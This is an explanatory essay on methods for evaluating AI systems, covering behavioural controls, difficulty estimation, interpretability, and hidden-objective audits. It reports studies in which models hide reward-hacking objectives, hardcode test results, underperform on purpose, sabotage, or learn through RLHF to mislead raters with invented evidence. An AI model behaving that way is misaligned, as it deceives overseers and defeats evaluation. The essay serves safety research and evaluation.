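The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, but the horse nearly always failed when the questioner didn't know it or was out of his sight. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof and straightened a little when he reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing it, but Hans stopped tapping when he saw the movement. Pfungst could also make him start and stop by leaning and straightening deliberately.

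Neither harder sums nor 300 correct answers would have revealed the cue Hans was using. The correct answers would only have shown that he was reliable in front of people who knew the answer. Pfungst found the cause by removing the suspected cue while keeping everything else the same, and then by supplying the cue alone.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a chest X-ray classifier relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. She can cover the label and see whether accuracy falls. Accuracy could also fall because any covered patch disrupts the classifier, so she should cover an equally large patch elsewhere on other copies of the images and compare the results. If only covering the label lowers accuracy, the classifier was using the label as a shortcut.

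If accuracy doesn't fall, she has ruled out the label but no other cue. The main weakness of such controls compared with random sampling is that they only test cues somebody already suspects.

### Changes with a known effect

She can also change the input when she knows what effect the change should have. Under the refund policy, a different customer name shouldn't alter the decision, but moving the purchase from 20 days ago to 40 should. She needs both kinds of change because a model that refuses everyone would pass every name test, and a model that reacts to every change would pass the date test.

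She should also run each letter twice without changing it and count how often the decision changes. Suppose it changes for 8% of 300 letters, and for 10% when she replaces the name. The two-point difference could easily be chance. The direction of the changes can be much more informative. If names made no difference, about as many refusals would turn into refunds as refunds into refusals. If 27 of the 30 changes that follow a new name turn a refund into a refusal, the new names are almost certainly the reason.

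Some matched changes can reveal errors even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked comparison questions, such as whether one place is further south than another, and then reversed them. If a model answered no both times, one of its answers was wrong, whichever place is further south.

### Fair tests for infants, chimpanzees and machines

Failures can be as misleading as successes. Babies who drop their favourite toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore test them with puppet shows in which an object either rests on a surface or floats in the air. The babies look longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

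Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should check whether a machine and the humans it is compared with faced different practical constraints before they conclude from the machine's strange mistakes that it works quite unlike a human mind. He calls comparisons that allow for such constraints "species-fair".

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers this much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

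He recommends giving machines human limits where possible. Elsayed and colleagues did this with adversarial images, which are altered in ways people usually can't see. They placed a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled the networks. To make the networks call a cat a dog, they had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

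Researchers can also place people under a machine's constraints, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a classifier's labels. In other cases, people and machines need different versions of the task. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but the patches had been selected through experiments on people. When other researchers used the networks to select the patches, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

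Unfair comparisons can put people at a disadvantage too. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can do many trials without tiring, whereas people's results may get worse with fatigue.

Firestone's example of a difference that remains in a fair test is the ability to tell whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on abstract visual problems. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape encloses another, but judged sameness at or barely above chance. Kim and colleagues took this as a fundamental limit of networks that pass information only forwards, without feedback. However, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded from their own visual reasoning experiments, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that feedback may not be necessary. Failing a fair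 test is good evidence that an ability is missing, but a later experiment may still show that the test or the choice of networks was the problem.

Firestone mainly wants to know how similar human and machine minds are. He observes that a small child would probably get a low behaviour score on Brain-Score, which ranks networks by their similarity to the human brain.

A company that wants to use a model has a different purpose, and the fairest test isn't always the most useful one. If the model will receive only the customer's letter, the company needs to know how it performs without the refund policy. Testing it again with the policy is still worthwhile, because the company may find that adding one page to the prompt solves the problem.

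### Failures with other causes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the same distinction to language models. They complain that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom ask whether its failures have a cause other than lack of competence, a mistake they call auxiliary oversight.

A model may fail a test of an ability because the test also demands something unrelated to that ability. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The probabilities often showed more knowledge of grammar than the replies did. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill, and people also use correct grammar without being able to explain it.

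Another cause is that people and models are prepared differently. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

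A model may also fail a problem because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but needed larger jars because the ___ was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" for the blank, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. An evaluator who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

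One process inside a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still had memorised answers from training. The memorised answers made its results on new problems worse until further training removed them.

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to decide whether a demand is irrelevant. Webb and colleagues found that models match or surpass average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool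 such as a program that runs code. People have to keep track of positions too, but Millière and Rathkopf suggest that this hinders them less, particularly when they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

Webb and colleagues' explanation can be tested, since a model that can count by running code should solve the shuffled puzzles. Without such a test, a model's defenders could blame any failure on some irrelevant demand of the task, much as simulation theorists can blame any wrong prediction on the simulation's inputs. Hu and Frank's explanation is convincing because they removed the demand and the models often did better.

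### Methods that aren't human

The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny a system's competence because it doesn't use a human method, even if it performs as well as people do. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the computation is. They would count a model as competent at addition if it had a general method, however strange, but not if it had only memorised a large table of sums, because it couldn't handle new ones.

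A strange method does not prove that a system is incompetent. Someone who said that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't really add because it doesn't carry digits would be judging the method and ignoring the results. Critics also tend to compare machines with people at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

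An evaluator might still worry that an unfamiliar method will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems. If competence depends on generality, she has to find out how general the method is, and she can't learn that from successes on one kind of problem. If a person and a model each answer 300 test problems without error, she can trust them equally on problems drawn in the same way. But she knows much more about how the person will do on other problems, because teachers have seen thousands of children learn to add and nobody has comparable experience with a new model. She therefore has less reason to expect the model to succeed on those problems, though its unfamiliar method isn't evidence that it will fail.

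The worry is realistic, because the small Llama model collapsed on numbers longer than those in its training. But testing can address it, since the researchers found the problem just by giving the model longer sums.

Testing every kind of case separately takes many more trials. If she spreads 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of letter and finds no failures, the failure rate on any one kind could still be almost 10%, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. To lower that limit to 1% for each kind, she would need 3,000 trials. She also has to decide what counts as a different kind, and will probably choose distinctions that seem important to her. Few people would have thought to sort programming questions by parameter names, but those names made Gemma go wrong. Adding random samples from real use helps, because they don't depend on her distinctions.

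### Estimating difficulty from the results

An evaluator who can't use human difficulty as a guide can estimate difficulty from the results of AI systems. The simplest way is the Rasch model, a basic form of the item response theory that Dreyfuss and Raux borrowed. As *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) explains, it gives system $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and item $n$ a difficulty $b_n$, and the probability of a right answer is

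$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_n)}}$$

A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 points lower, 12%. The analyst tests many systems on many items and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. An item that most systems miss receives a high difficulty, even if children can solve it. METR's time horizon is based on a similar idea, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people, so it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

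The resulting numbers are easy to overinterpret. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that "ability" here refers only to performance in one benchmark's domain under one test procedure. Estimates of difficulty can also be imprecise, because there are often few models relative to the number of items. To reduce this imprecision, the paper uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of a right-or-wrong score, so that a confident right answer counts for more than a lucky one.

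The Rasch model also assumes that a single ability explains all the results. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares this assumption with the alternatives for planning problems and reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities. If models differ in these abilities, two models can have the same average score but fail on different problems.

### Predicting new items

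To predict results on an item that no system has tried, an analyst needs a description of the item. *Beyond Scores* (2026) records which of many detailed abilities each mathematics problem requires, and estimates how much of each ability a model has. Researchers usually measure such predictions by their AUC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

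*Beyond Scores* reports an average AUC above 0.81 for new problems from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for other benchmarks. All of these benchmarks cover mathematics, so the second result doesn't show that the method would work in other subjects, such as law.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a wider range of questions. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual a question is, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about someone's false belief, for example, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half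 the time.

Many of the scales come from human psychology, but Zhou and colleagues didn't have to assume that the models think like people. They used each model's own results to learn how the demands affect its success. Unlike abilities in the Rasch model, a model's abilities on these scales don't change when the analyst adds or removes other models.

The scales also revealed problems with the validity of existing benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what their designers say they measure. One set of civil service exam questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also relies heavily on several other abilities, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover so few levels of difficulty that they can hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

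Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor for each of 15 models, using the demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training, and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. Much of the drop from 0.81 to 0.75 came from models trained to reason at length. The best model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and Zhou and colleagues say they had too few very hard questions to challenge models of that level. This would be a greater problem with current models.

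As a rough calculation, suppose a system fails on 20% of questions and someone checks the 10% of its answers with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, she will catch about 35% of the failures with an AUC of 0.84, and about 27% with 0.75. Choosing answers at random would catch 10%, as would choosing by human difficulty for ChatGPT 3.5. The predictions are clearly useful, but she would still miss most of the failures.

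In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) used the text of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They trained on one of 11 scenarios at a time, such as mathematics or facts from Wikipedia. The predictions were good within a scenario but worse in a new one. In a new scenario, they were still of some use for ranking models on a given question, but the AUC was much closer to 0.5, or chance level, for ranking questions by how likely one model was to answer them correctly. An evaluator judging a single system needs the second ranking. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile across models, so the predictions were even worse for most models.

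The results probably differ from Zhou and colleagues' because of how the predictors were trained. Zhou and colleagues' predictors had learned from many tasks and benchmarks before being tested on a new one, while Shang and colleagues trained theirs on a single scenario. Someone who wants to use such a predictor for refund letters should therefore include some refund letters in its training data. Shang and colleagues also advise against substituting predictions for direct tests on representative cases.

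## Examining the computation itself

An evaluator with access to a network's internals can measure parts of its process instead of imagining them. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying, which they could not have learned from its correct answers alone.

A researcher starts by guessing what the network computes, just as a teacher diagnosing a pupil starts by guessing how the pupil reasoned. She looks for internal activity that should exist if the guess is right, changes that activity, and checks whether the output changes as she predicted. Then she tests the guess on the cases where it is most likely to fail.

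### From a guess to an experiment

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher might guess that the model looks up the city while processing the landmark's name and later copies it into the answer. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the guess is right, the activations for the landmark's name should encode the city.

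She can check this with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. She records the activations $h$ for hundreds of landmarks and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for landmarks in Paris and low for the rest. If the probe also works on landmarks left out of its training, the activations contain information about the city. This is only a correlation. Another probe might find the number of letters in the landmark's name, which presumably plays no part in the answer.

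To find out whether the model uses the information, she has to change it. *Activation patching* does this in three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. She first runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt as usual. In the third run, she uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris", those activations were enough to cause that answer in this context.

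Researchers often express the effect as a fraction. Let $m$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Eiffel}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch, the patch has produced 6/8, or 75%, of the full change.

Even a complete change wouldn't prove her guess. The activations might carry the landmark's identity, with later layers looking up its city, which would also produce "Paris". She can tell the two accounts apart by patching the same activations into "The Colosseum was completed in". If the model answers 1889, the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the activations carried more than a city.

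Patching can also fail even when it targets the right component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the inserted values may not fit their new context, several parts of the network may do the same job, or the information may be spread over many activations. It therefore looks for a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, removing the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control, for the same reason that someone testing an X-ray classifier should cover a second area of the image.

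*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory patching, which typically tries components one at a time to find the important ones, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to check that a proposed mechanism includes everything the task needs. Evaluators have reason to be wary of results that come only from exploration. A search over 40 layers and 10 positions makes 400 tests, and if each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 20 would seem to matter even if none did.

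### Learned features and attribution graphs

Patching can locate information without revealing what it is. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations in terms of features. In the most common version, the sparse autoencoder, this means finding directions $d_i$ and strengths $a_i$ such that

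$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

with nearly all the strengths equal to zero for any given token. Someone then looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "Texas". Like a probe's result, the name reports a correlation.

Ameisen and colleagues used a related network called a transcoder, whose features reproduce the output of certain layers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each token. They used these features to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output.

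For example, a small 18-layer model continued the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A graph of the model's computation shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and from those features to one for writing "DAG".

The graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace part of the original network. Without corrections, the best replacement for the small model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. To draw a graph for a prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features missed on that prompt. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between tokens. The outputs match exactly only because of these corrections, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only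 for the given input.

An attribution graph is therefore a detailed hypothesis about causes. The causal evidence comes from changing features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the acronym example, the features for writing "DA" weakened, as the graph predicted.

### Projection in the naming of features

A researcher still has to decide what the texts that activate a feature have in common, label the feature, and arrange the labelled features into an account of how the model reached its answer. She will probably find the account most convincing when it resembles how she would have reached the answer herself. She can therefore still project her own reasoning onto the model through the labels, even though every number in the graph came from the network.

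Ameisen and colleagues found that labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every two-digit sum. From the texts alone, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They suspect that labels are much less accurate for the many features involved in refusing requests, where a complete check is impossible. They also had to group related features by hand because no automated method produced all the groups they needed.

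An explanation based on a model's features can be tested, because an intervention can refute its predictions. When researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, it answered 91. The second result refutes the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That explanation fits the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it predicts 92 in the second case, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. A rater who only imagines the reasoning behind an answer has no comparable way to discover a mistake.

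An intervention can help researchers choose between explanations only if those explanations predict different results. Suppose a feature is active just before a model writes "I'm not sure", and a researcher names it "doubt". She suppresses it, and the model answers without hesitation. She would expect this result whether the feature represents doubt or only makes the words "I'm not sure" more likely. To distinguish the two, she could ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and check whether suppressing the feature raises that number.

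*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds both parts of this problem in published work. Intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours, which leaves the feature's role unclear, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes such failures to tasks where the evidence fits more than one explanation. The title refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

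Researchers have had to qualify some well-known results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that patching part of an activation can change a behaviour through a direction the model doesn't normally depend on. It also cites Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. The concepts a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder.

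Interventions can also be too lenient a test. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They typically changed several features at once, used whichever layer gave the largest effect, and checked whether other features moved in the right direction. Their replacement model predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much worse after many layers. An evaluator of such a study should ask whether the researchers wrote down their predictions before intervening and whether they tested a rival explanation.

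### How much an explanation covers

A well-tested explanation may still cover only a small part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but they couldn't trace why. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, meaning activity that the features did not reproduce.

Holding the model's attention fixed leaves another gap. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs.

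Results from one prompt may not carry over to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, so any feature in a graph of one prompt would be inactive in at least one of the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also cites evidence that features from sparse autoencoders can fail to transfer to different kinds of data.

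Analysing each prompt separately is slow because someone has to interpret a graph that often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after the researchers discard the less important parts. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an AI agent acts over many steps in changing conditions.

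For these reasons, a company can't certify its refund model by examining even fifty letters. But a graph may reveal an unsuspected cause. If the customer's name contributes strongly to a refusal, the evaluator can change the names in 300 letters and count how many decisions change. That test is easy to run, and its result doesn't depend on whether she labelled the features correctly.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

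Researchers can test whether looking inside a model helps by hiding something in it for others to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores in ways its designers didn't intend (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

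Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is little evidence of which methods helped. The same people can't try again with different tools, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) solved this problem by giving the same task to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

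The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed about 43% of the time, so pooling many agents' findings gained rather little. The agents may have tended to fail in the same way, since Anthropic reports that they fixated on early hypotheses. Or the pooling may have missed some correct findings.

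Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to the agent's success. In one investigation, interpretability results suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour. The researchers had used this task while developing the agent, so its success rate may be higher than it would be on a new task.

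A larger follow-up is less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for instance, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

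With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write varied opening texts, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools, which had the target write the user's messages or continue a reply that someone else had started, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

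Tools that use a model's internals helped only with the easiest targets. The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through documents describing it and the other half through example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess by showing them replies that kept the behaviour secret, and for some models they also penalised confessions. The table shows how the average success rate with five internal tools differed from the rate with conversation alone.

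| How the model learned the behaviour | Saw only replies that kept the secret | Also penalised for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | About the same | 3.8 points lower |

A tool can make an investigation worse by suggesting false leads. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, and the altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool. In other cases, the agent failed to use good evidence from the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

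On one kind of model, though, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success rate at finding a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and AI governance, and the agent then questioned the model about policy until the bias appeared. With two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so finding the bias didn't require interpretability.

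The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different target models, agents and tools, and the first also allowed a search of the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues' results still agree with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that interpretability tools didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict Gemma's behaviour. Unusually difficult targets are unlikely to explain Sheshadri and colleagues' results, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces inside a network. Faults that arise in ordinary training may therefore be harder to find.

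But conversation isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Audits work better on easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent to examine five models that might be sabotaging Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would miss a saboteur.

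### Detecting an unusual process without describing it

If people introduce projection by naming features, one way to avoid it is to leave the features unnamed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose an AI system guards a building and people judge its work by the camera pictures. The pictures look the same whether the building is safe or the system has tampered with the cameras, but the system's computation should differ.

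*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the task more exactly. An evaluator has a model $f$ and a trusted set of cases,

$$D_T = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)\}$$

on which she knows that the model behaves normally. For a new input $x$, she wants to know whether $f(x)$ comes from the mechanisms behind the trusted cases or from a different one. She needs a measure of how similar two computations are, but she doesn't need to understand either of them. A company could use refund letters that its staff had checked thoroughly as the trusted set, and then flag any new letter that the model processed in an unusual way.

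An early version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Its models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. It put the outputs of probes at every layer into a list $x$, worked out the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists, and measured how far a new case lay from the mean:

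$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

With a single probe, this would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The detector was then tested on distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's, which was demanding because it had not been given either kind before.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much two cases depend on the same weights in the network. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors and found that some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

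False alarms are one reason for caution. Suppose a company's model handles 10,000 letters and decides ten of them for the wrong reason. A detector that catches nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the rest will flag about 500 harmless letters, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. The detector would still help the company a lot, since checking 500 letters at random would find an average of only 0.5 of the ten. But an unusual computation may just reflect an unusual letter, so someone has to judge each alarm.

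The choice of trusted cases matters even more. If the model relied on a shortcut in those cases, the detector will treat the shortcut as normal. Clever Hans's correct answers in front of his owner would have made a bad trusted set, because he usually found the answer by watching the questioner. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence, such as results from controls like Pfungst's, that the system reached its trusted answers in an acceptable way.

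It is also unclear what counts as one mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a detector may not need deep descriptions of what each mechanism does, but does need a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms. Current methods identify which features are active, but this doesn't divide the network into mechanisms.

An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He says ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now while it studies why models perform well.

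ARC's main work has the related aim of estimating, from a model's weights, how often the model will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in a sample. This would be very valuable for rare failures, because an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm is accurate on average over networks with random weights, and ARC doesn't yet have a full account of how to handle the structure that training adds.

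## Judging work that raters cannot check themselves

A company can check its model's refund decisions against its own policy. But if it asks the model whether that policy is legal in Portugal, and nobody on the staff is a lawyer, they can only judge whether the answer sounds like it came from someone who knows Portuguese law. They will imagine a lawyer's reasoning behind it without knowing how a lawyer would reason.

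### What raters go by

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers they cannot check themselves. In the study, 301 people in the United States saw a series of questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were trivia. Others came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and were mostly too hard for the participants to answer themselves.

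With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers separated right from wrong better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

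A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with none least. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text made them more confident without helping them tell which answers were right.

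Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers overall, but the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers chose questions spread across the models' confidence levels, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, probably fewer than people would expect from ordinary use. The models' low accuracy can't explain the low AUCs, because an AUC doesn't depend on how often the model is right.

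Steyvers and colleagues inserted phrases such as "I am not sure" whether or not the model was confident, and people responded sensibly to them. When the researchers analysed only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer could help raters by tying a model's hedges to its measured confidence. Unless a developer has done this, a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is right.

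### What happens when developers train for approval

Raters' impressions have a larger effect when a developer trains a model on them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small 7-billion-parameter models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common name for preference training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

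The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. For the passages, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Rise in raters' error rate | Rise in share of wrong outputs that raters approved |
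|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that careful readers had accepted | 6.0 points | 15.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 9.4 points | 7.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs that passed two easy tests | 14.3 points | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. Instead, the first model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the raters' own tests despite being partly wrong.

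Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, with no human judgement involved, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The result for programs is therefore evidence about training that optimises for a weak check resembling what raters do. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and the time limits were short. A rater with a whole day would probably have caught more of the errors, but someone who lacks the expertise to check an answer at all may do no better with a day than with three minutes.

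A model can come to mislead raters without anything in the training aiming at deception. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving far from the original model $\pi$. If the training worked perfectly, the new model would give output $y$ to request $x$ with probability

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the scoring function fitted to raters' choices. Correctness doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the result only as far as it affects the score.

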